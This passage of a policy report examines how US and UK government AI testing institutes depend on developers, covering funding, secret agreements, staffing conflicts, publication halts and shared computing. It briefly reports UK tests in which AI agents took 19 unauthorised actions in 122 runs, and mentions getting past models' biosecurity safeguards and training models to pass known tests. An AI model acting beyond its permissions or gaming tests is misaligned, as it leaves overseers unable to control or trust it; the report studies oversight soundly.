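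## The US government's AI testing centre and its agreements with developers

The government testers who would face that pressure work at a small centre inside NIST that has been renamed twice in three years. It opened as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff still test models, often before release, and still depend on developers to provide them.

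### No statute and a small budget

The institute grew out of a 2023 executive order that President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. The institute survived, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented its first renaming as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". It still had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give it that standing, but none had passed. Without a statute, a Commerce secretary can rename the centre, redirect it or probably close it without Congress's approval.

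Congress gives the centre about $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre had about $15 million to spend in 2026, because it could also draw on a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years. The loan probably explains why Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer puts it at just over one-sixth. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

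CAISI cannot block a release, and neither the government nor the companies have to act on its findings. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, can block one, and in June the department's export controls took two Anthropic models off the market. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among White House officials, cabinet secretaries and business leaders.

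### What developers supply and what they get back

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Each memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to suggest ways to make the models safer and to study testing methods with each company.

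NIST added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having already renegotiated the two older ones to match Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. Developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets testers measure what a model would do for someone who got round its safeguards, whereas testing the public version may show little more than that the model refuses to help. Experts from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. In return, the companies get information about their models, which NIST expects to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

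The terms are not public. The administration did not disclose the details of the May agreements, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders therefore cannot check how early a company must hand over a model, whether it can object to a report, or how much notice it must give before leaving. Because participation is voluntary, a company can presumably withhold its next model, though it cannot take back what the testers have already learned.

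Within weeks of the May announcement, White House officials had CAISI take it down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

### Tester and contact point

Lutnick also made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, joint research and best practice. The same office therefore tests the companies' models and manages the government's relationship with them. The two jobs help each other up to a point, since an official who talks to a developer every week will probably hear about a new model sooner. But the centre has more reason than the FDA to avoid offending the companies it tests, because a drug company needs the FDA's approval even after falling out with it, while no developer needs CAISI's.

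Testers can depend on companies for explanations as well as access. A former federal official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* described earlier government testing, including by intelligence agencies, as "a lot of hand holding" from developers, who explained what they expected a model to do. The official said agencies now felt ready to test models themselves. That would remove one source of bias, because a developer who explains a model also suggests what to test.

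### The voluntary review in the June executive order

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI testing in May 2026 but postponed the signing hours beforehand, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and fearing it could hurt American companies competing with China. According to CyberScoop, the draft would have given the government 90 days to study a new model. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

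Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the review covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. A developer may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

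Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three would still comply with the order. Coverage depends only on cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review, and the government would have to rely on the centre's own agreements. Under the order, none of this may be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

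The order does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work, and NIST's director has only a consulting role. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The centre has since regained some influence, and a Reuters report carried by CNA in October described it as having a role in the administration's testing framework.

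The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary review would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. So far the larger ones have cooperated. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. But the export controls on Anthropic's models came in the same month as the order. Any company considering refusal would remember them, so the review may be less voluntary in practice than it is in law.

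The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the detailed framework. Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that officials went through the draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies on 4 August, but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

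There are good reasons to keep parts of the agreements secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn which capabilities worry the government most. Neither reason applies to the timetable, the division of responsibilities or what happens after a bad result. The FDA also negotiates its review goals with drug companies, but it then publishes the text and invites comments before Congress votes.

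### How a CRADA works

The agreements with developers mainly concern access to models. For joint research, a federal laboratory can use a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress created in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but it may not pay the company. The company may contribute all of these and money. Since the government is not buying anything, the laboratory generally does not have to hold a competition under procurement law.

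Each side normally keeps the inventions that its own employees make. The government gets a free licence to use the company's inventions. The company can choose an exclusive licence to inventions by the laboratory's employees within an agreed field. The laboratory can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years.

Congress wrote these rules with patents in mind, but a test for AI models consists mostly of questions, answers and scoring software. The individual contract therefore largely determines who holds the questions and who may publish the scores.

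### Scale AI and DualChem

Scale AI, which supplies training data and builds tests for AI models, announced a CRADA with the institute in February 2025. The first result was DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

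Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the idea came out of the company's early contacts with the institute. He said Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. In the NIH alcohol trial, by contrast, companies discussed the design with researchers who needed their money.

Scale's ownership is more of a problem. In June 2025, four months after the partnership began, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's own AI work. Scale has also earned much of its revenue from other developers, although Google reportedly planned to stop using it after Meta invested. The government can therefore evaluate all of these developers using a test written by a company that is nearly half owned by one of them and sells to others. Meta was not among the five companies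 whose agreements the government had announced or renegotiated by May 2026, but its stake in Scale gives it a financial link to the centre's test.

No evidence has emerged that Scale designed DualChem to favour anyone. The main risk is that models will see the questions before the test. Fenkell stressed that this must never happen, because a model can learn to do well on a familiar test. A company that sells training data and also holds secret test questions has to keep those two businesses strictly separate, but its customers have reason to want less separation. The centre could reduce the risk cheaply by keeping the final questions itself and rescoring a random sample of models, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings.

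Scale also hopes to do more of this work. Fenkell said the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cared about. The offer is useful to such a small centre, but each new test would make the government more dependent on one supplier and less likely to find fault with it.

### The departures of Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware, and was out four days after he started.

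MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The Commerce Department gave a vaguer explanation, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction while he was still completing his paperwork.

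Burns had dealt with the main conflict of interest that federal law addresses by giving up his shares. Some concern about him would still have been reasonable, because loyalty to former colleagues can outlast a shareholding. Officials in this position usually stay out of decisions about their former employer for a time. That would have been awkward at a centre that tests only a handful of developers, but a deputy could have handled Anthropic's models. If the White House's real objection was to Anthropic, no divestment by Burns would have resolved it.

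His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to CNA, six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, and a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The informal reporting arrangements that former officials described to the Associated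 Press in November are consistent with this plan.

### The halt in publication

CAISI used to publish some of its work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions one example, an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, but testing continued inside the government.

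The halt lasted longer than that reason would suggest. The White House finalised the framework in August, but the Associated Press reported in November that the centre was still not publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

Publication matters more to CAISSI than it would to a regulator, which can order a company to fix a fault even if the public never hears about it. CAISSI has no such power, but when it publishes a report, customers, investors and legislators can press the company to act. For now, a private company can tell the public more about some tests than the government can. Scale released overall results for DualChem after the centre's own assessments had stopped appearing.

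Developers publish some government findings in their own reports, but this is a poor substitute. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models listed several weaknesses found by British testers and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer weaknesses, or the companies may have been unable or unwilling to publish its findings. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the agreements or the assessments.

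### Capture, political direction or too little money

The evidence of industry influence is strongest for the executive order. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions said that David Sacks secured the 30-day limit and kept the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had left the White House by then. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the clause against licensing.

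Whether this amounts to capture depends on why Sacks did it. He may sincerely believe that long reviews slow innovation, as he has warned publicly, and an investor could believe this without any company asking him to act on it. One anonymous account of an adviser's lobbying is not enough to establish that the industry sought and caused the result, but investigators with access to the correspondence could follow it up.

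Regulatory capture does not explain the rest of the record well. Security officials ordered the publication halt, while OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve the centre's power. That same month, OpenAI published a policy blueprint calling for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. This support makes it hard to argue that the industry as a whole wanted the centre silenced. It does not show that the centre is rigorous, since OpenAI may simply prefer a familiar civilian tester to the NSA. The removal of Burns also does not fit the usual revolving-door story, because the White House thought he was too close to a developer.

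Political direction would account for more of these events. The White House removed one director, stopped publication and was planning to take over some of the centre's senior staff. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute argued that the administration's priorities had shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (quoted in R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). He was concerned that officials would treat companies according to their political standing.

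The same explanation also has a less partisan version. Security agencies have a real reason to classify some results when models can carry out cyberattacks, and the Journal describes a contest over which agencies should control the testing, which Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were winning. This would explain withholding technical details, but it is a less convincing reason for publishing nothing at all, since an unclassified summary could show whether a model had passed.

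Lack of money explains the centre's limited capacity. Transformer reports that Britain's institute has more than three times as many staff, and a smaller centre will test less and rely more on companies like Scale. But posting a finished report costs almost nothing, so a small budget cannot explain the halt in publication. The budget is also partly a political choice. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed its sponsors to propose, while a broader draft bill would authorise $100 million.

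Political control could also make capture easier later. To soften a finding at an agency with a public record and a protected director, a company would have to persuade many people, and outsiders might notice. If a centre reports informally to a few officials and publishes nothing, the company would need to persuade only those officials. Some of them could also be considering whether the government should take a stake in the company, as the Commerce Department already holds shares in Intel.

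Internal records could distinguish between these explanations better than more interviews could. They would show which findings officials delayed or changed, who asked them to, and whether officials treated companies in favour with the president differently from Anthropic.

### The case for moving closer to the White House

The dispute over Anthropic's models is the best argument for the move. CAISI had the technical knowledge, but the people making the decision were elsewhere and barely used it. Testers working beside those people could explain results before a decision and correct misunderstandings the same day. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. According to Transformer, Britain's institute, whose chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, seems to have more influence across its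 government than CAISI has had. The British institute also has a much larger budget, so closeness may not be the main reason.

More funding is the less certain benefit. The White House can request it, but Congress controls the centre's regular budget and may not want to fund testing whose results it cannot see.

Critics fear that officials will change or tone down findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice also argues that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and neglects risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Rules could reduce both dangers while still letting the testers work with the White House. For example, the testers could brief officials first and then publish an unclassified summary by a fixed date, with someone outside the offices that promote AI deciding what to remove. An informal arrangement has none of these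 safeguards and may leave no record of who asked for a change.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's role into law, making it harder for an administration to sideline or close the centre. The act would also commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered going further and putting it in another department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing for safety. One candidate is the Energy Department, which has national security expertise but also a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

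## The UK AI Security Institute and the companies it tests

In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and moved its AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The institute looks for much the same dangers as CAISSI but has more money and staff. Developers take part voluntarily in both countries, but most of the companies Britain wants to test are American. In September 2026 it became clear that the institute's access depended on the White House as well as on the companies.

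### An institute without legal powers

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let British officials test their models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The task force that did this work became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its current name in 2025. It had £100 million in public funding, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart at the time. The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to an article for CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy.

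The institute cannot order a company to change a model or delay a release, and it does not certify that models are safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of evaluation was too weak to rule out every risk, and that some experiments that would give more confidence could only be done inside the companies.

A developer can refuse any request, as the government learned within weeks of Sunak's announcement. Officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. Officials decided they could do the testing they wanted through a chat interface and dropped the request, which they privately admitted had been a mistake. According to TIME, they thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to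 risk losing access.

When the institute tests a model on its developer's computers, employees who watch the tests could adjust the model to pass them. The institute and the companies agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. They ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, reasoning that a model able to plan advanced experiments with the harmless virus could also plan them with the dangerous one. These are good safeguards, though the institute presumably has to trust the companies not to keep logs.

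The detailed access terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may veto a report. TIME found that the institute often does not disclose its results or whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Once a model is on sale, the institute can test it much as any customer could, which gives the developer less control over what the institute publishes, though the developer can still respond by withholding its next model from the institute.

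Parliament has had difficulty getting answers too. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet the institute. In September it complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had waited almost two months for confirmation. The government reorganisation that month may explain some of the delay.

### Recruits from the laboratories

The institute hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CEPA credits these hires with building trust between the institute and the companies. Irving had worked at both companies. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer until September 2026, came from OpenAI.

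Ian Hogarth, the institute's first chair, was a technology investor who had backed dozens of AI start-ups. When the government appointed him to lead the task force in June 2023, it said he would sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) or tools to make them safe. Selling was a better remedy than recusal, because a chair who stepped aside from every discussion of a major developer would miss much of the institute's work. The sale did not remove every interest, since companies an investor still holds may buy from those developers or compete with them.

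For other staff, the general civil-service rules apply. Officials must declare shareholdings that they could use their position to benefit, and they may need permission, sometimes with a waiting period, before they take a job outside government. A researcher who joins from an AI laboratory may find it hard to comply by selling their shares, because shares in a private company often have no open market and employees may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. A new tester could therefore need a former employer's help to end their financial interest in it.

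People also move from government to the companies. Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, two years after he negotiated the first access agreement. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government what assessment it had made before allowing this, and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to manage. ARIA does not test models, so the case is weak evidence about the institute's own staff, but her second question would be just as relevant to a senior evaluator.

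None of these moves shows that anyone softened a finding. As with the SEC's lawyers, the effect depends on what the next employer wants, and an executive hiring a policy adviser probably wants someone who gets on well with ministers.

### Company money in the Alignment Project

The institute also does research with developers. In 2025, for example, it published a study of how corrupted training data can affect a model, conducted with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The result concerned a weakness common to models in general, so Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to want a particular answer.

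The financial ties are more direct in the Alignment Project, a fund the institute set up in July 2025 for outside research on keeping AI systems under human control. It opened with £15 million from a coalition that included the British and Canadian governments, charities, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered computing credits. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft joined, and the fund grew to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said its money would not influence which projects received grants.

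The grants go to outside researchers and do not pay the institute's testers, so the institute could still evaluate a developer's models if that developer stopped contributing. The companies also pay into a common fund, unlike the alcohol companies that negotiated over a single trial. The weakness is that the institute has to raise money from companies it tests. Receiving a fifth of the fund from one company is well above the 5% limit that the Society of General Internal Medicine set for its own budget, although losing a fifth of a grant fund would do less harm than losing a fifth of an operating budget. Moving the fund to a public research council would end the institute's role as fundraiser and would probably have few drawbacks.

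### Growth and testing in the same memoranda

DSIT signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The institute was part of DSIT throughout, so the same department negotiated investment with the companies and oversaw the people who tested their models. The memoranda are not legally binding. OpenAI's memorandum covers possible investment in British data centres, the use of its products in public services, and the sharing of technical information with the institute. Google DeepMind's includes joint safety research and access for British scientists to the company's research tools.

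Including testing in a broad agreement may help the institute, because a company that wants government contracts has another reason to provide its models. It could also damage its relations with ministers if it stopped cooperating with the testers. But the same connection gives ministers a reason to keep the testers quiet. TIME pointed out that the companies could expand in or withdraw from Britain's AI industry, which was worth £5.8 billion to the country in 2023 and which the government hoped would help a weak economy.

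The July reorganisation separated some of these functions and combined others. Responsibility for AI regulation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector moved with the institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A new taskforce at the centre of government will also pursue AI's potential for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The institute therefore moved from a department that promoted the AI industry to one that promotes the use of the industry's products.

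Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds his post in both departments. The departments also share control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which began investing in British companies in April 2026, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The magazine names Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug-discovery company, as one of the fund's companies. Isomorphic belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind, and Demis Hassabis runs both businesses. This conflict is much weaker than the one created by the US government's stake in Intel, because a poor test result for a Google chatbot would hardly change Isomorphic's value. It would become serious if the fund bought shares in a company whose models the institute tests.

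Leung's job combined these interests. Until the end of September 2026, she was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanks her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Her position gave the testers a direct route to the prime minister, while CAISI's staff had no equivalent in June. It also meant that someone responsible for finding faults in the companies' models helped attract their investment. She has since moved to a narrower role as the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's adviser on security, and the government is looking for a new prime ministerial adviser.

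### Findings a developer might not have wanted

If good relations with the companies made the institute timid, one would expect it to have published little that embarrassed them. Three evaluations from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on this.

The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in August 2025, according to CEPA. The article claims that these flaws would have let users develop biological weapons, which is probably too strong, because getting past a chatbot's safeguards is only one step towards making a weapon. Still, the testing made GPT-5 safer without any legal power behind it. CyberScoop reported a similar pattern that year, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed on their own websites that American and British government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities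 in their models. Companies have an obvious reason to publicise flaws they have already fixed.

In April 2026 the institute evaluated Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and published its report within a week. The institute warned that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already limited the model to selected organisations because of this danger. The report supported Anthropic's own account, so it is weak evidence that the institute is willing to contradict a developer.

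The third is a better test. In August 2026 the institute reported on tests in which AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, looked for software flaws. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* attributes the rest to OpenAI's agents and calls the institute one of the most direct critics of how such agents behave. Mythos 5 was not necessarily the worst model, since that depends on how many of the 122 runs used it. But the institute published a result that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, while it still needed access to Anthropic's next model.

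Mythos 5 was already in use when that report appeared, and none of the three evaluations is known to have stopped or delayed a release. Readers also cannot tell from the published record how often the institute held back a finding. The institute has released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so others can check its methods, but they cannot learn from the software alone what happened when the institute ran it on a particular unreleased model.

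### The White House asks to go first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute access to it. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. De Zoete told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

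Anthropic's decision is unlikely to have been retaliation for the August report, though it came less than a month later. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which had not embarrassed the company, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

A more convincing explanation emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety*, quotes a senior US official as saying that the office made the request "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to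 Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Koopman notes that Anthropic appeared to have complied already. The company had good reason to comply, because the US government had forced two of its models off the market in June.

The US government had a plausible security argument. A model that can find flaws in American computer systems is dangerous whoever has it, and officials wanted time to repair those systems before other countries received it. They had asked only to go first, so the British test of Astra is compatible with their request if the Americans had finished with the model by then.

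For pre-release testing, however, a delay can amount to a refusal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that Trump's June executive order already envisaged giving the US government an exclusive preview. If a developer finishes a model 35 days before launch and the US government uses all 30 days the order allows, British testers have five days left. They can study the public version after launch, but it is then too late to have flaws fixed before customers use it.

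The dispute ended quickly. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would again receive leading models before release. In his speech he partly credited a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers had spoken with technology executives. Asked how long the agreement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

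The episode suggests that the institute's relations with developers protect its access less than its supporters had hoped. It had spent three years earning their trust and still did not get to test one model. It regained access by lobbying the US government, which makes it dependent on that government. A British report that embarrassed American companies, or American officials who had approved a model, could now annoy the government that allows the testing.

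### Whether closeness helps or silences the testers

De Zoete argued in his letter that the institute's "trusted relationships" allow it to test models that represent large advances across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The record largely supports him. For years, developers gave the institute unreleased models though no law required it, and they fixed flaws it found. Its researchers could ask better questions because some had helped build such models. A CEPA article reaches a similar conclusion, but its author holds a Google-sponsored fellowship, and the expert it quotes most helped set up the institute and is now founding an AI company.

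"We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid when testing was purely voluntary. The dropped request for model weights is the clearest example of this pressure. Officials may have been right that they did not need the weights in 2023, but they made that judgement while worried about losing access altogether. Irving has said the institute would ask again, more forcefully, if it came to need them.

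This caution probably has the most effect before the testers write a report, when they decide what to ask for and how hard to press. Once they have a striking result, as in August, publishing it also serves the institute, whose reputation depends on finding things the companies missed. Setting a fixed date for publishing a summary of every pre-release test would remove some of the remaining pressure and help CAISSI's testers too, because developers would know that a critical summary was routine and not a hostile act. Some developers might refuse to take part on those terms, but that would at least show how much the current arrangement depends on discretion.

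A law could go further by requiring developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. Before the 2024 election the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but testing was still voluntary two years later. Under such a law, a developer that withheld its next model after a critical report would have to give up British customers. The law would offer less protection against the US government. If the US government again barred foreign nationals from a model, as it did with Anthropic's in June, the developer could not submit the model and would have to delay its British launch until the US government lifted the ban.

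## Computing power shared between governments and AI companies

A legal right to test a model is of little use without chips to run it on, and technology companies own most of the suitable ones. Public bodies and companies share computing power in three ways. A company may lend it to a public body, as Microsoft and Nvidia have done for American researchers. A government may lend it to companies, as the EU plans to do for small firms. The two sides may also build a data centre together and split its capacity.

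### Why testing uses so much computing

Testing an AI agent costs far more than asking a chatbot a few hundred questions, because a single attempt at a task can run for hours and testers have to repeat it many times. As a hypothetical example, if an institute gives an agent 200 tasks and runs each one 20 times under each of three set-ups, at $20 of computing per attempt, the 12,000 attempts cost $240,000. Forty such tests would use up nearly all of CAISSI's $10 million annual budget. Running fewer attempts saves money but makes rare behaviour easier to miss. If an agent does something dangerous in 2% of runs, testers who run it 20 times have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it.

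Outside researchers also need chips to train small models, modify larger ones and study how they work internally. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that such resources are often unavailable outside wealthy organisations.

More government chips solve only part of the problem for the leading closed models. Developers have refused to hand over these models' weights, so the company being tested usually also supplies the computing power, on machines it owns or rents. A government's own machines help most with research and with models whose weights anyone can download.

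### Company gifts to American researchers

The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to give academics computing time, data and access to models. Microsoft contributed $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud service, and Nvidia gave $30 million, of which $24 million was computing time, according to FedScoop. Nvidia spread its contribution over two years. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported that federal agencies and the private sector would each provide tens of millions of dollars.

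Another company, Voltage Park, later offered a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the NSF. That equals about 114 chips running for a year, which is generous for university researchers but tiny by a large developer's standards.

Unlike cash, credits can be spent only with the donor, and some donors also choose the purpose. OpenAI, for example, offered credits for research on AI safety and evaluation, so a researcher could use OpenAI's credits to study OpenAI's models. Such research can still be sound, but the donor has some influence over which studies come next because it can decline to renew the credits.

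The NSF does not regulate AI companies, so a donor cannot expect it to treat the donor's products leniently in return. If Microsoft withdrew, researchers using Azure would have to move or abandon their projects. CSET points out that many of the pilot's computing resources come from systems the NSF already funded, so the pilot would continue.

### The Energy Department's Genesis Mission

The US Energy Department has much more computing power of its own. Its Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to connect the supercomputers and data of 17 national laboratories with companies' AI systems. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs (4 × 10²¹ low-precision calculations per second), using about 230 megawatts.

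In December 2025 the department signed memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, AMD and Amazon Web Services (insideHPC, *Genesis Mission*, 2025). It then set up a public–private partnership, a consortium of companies, universities and laboratories (University of Washington, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium*, 2026). By July 2026 members had committed more than $800 million in computing, cloud credits, access to models, expertise and direct funding, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). The total probably overstates what the companies gave up, because a cloud provider can value its credits at the price it charges customers, while spare capacity costs it much less to provide.

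In October 2025 Reuters reported that the department had also formed a $1 billion partnership with AMD to build two supercomputers. The department would host them, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and both sides would use the computing power. If a partner failed, the department might have to buy the equipment housed in its own laboratory or lose the capacity. A partner that had provided only cloud credits would be easier to replace. The department has also said that Genesis products will be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that they should work on different makers' chips, which would make it easier to change suppliers.

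The Energy Department cannot block an AI model, but scientists from its laboratories help the Commerce Department test models for national security risks. Some of these scientists may therefore evaluate a model from a company that supports their own laboratory's research. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, the meeting that helped launch the partnerships included Michael Kratsios, one of the two White House officials reportedly due to oversee some of CAISSI's senior staff. Moving CAISSI to the Energy Department, as some lawmakers have considered, would give its testers better computers but bring them closer to that department's corporate partners.

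### The EU's planned gigafactories

The European Commission wants companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres that can train and run very large models. Each would cost at least €4–5 billion. In its original proposal, published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission argued that "co-investing with industry players" would serve the public by expanding Europe's computing capacity for science, government and business.

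The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership that includes the EU and participating countries, opened the competition on 30 July 2026. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) specify two project sizes. The chip counts below are in H100 equivalents, a performance measure that lets bidders use other chips.

| | Medium gigafactory | Large gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| Projects planned | 4 | 3 |
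| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the opening phase, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for expansion, per project | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

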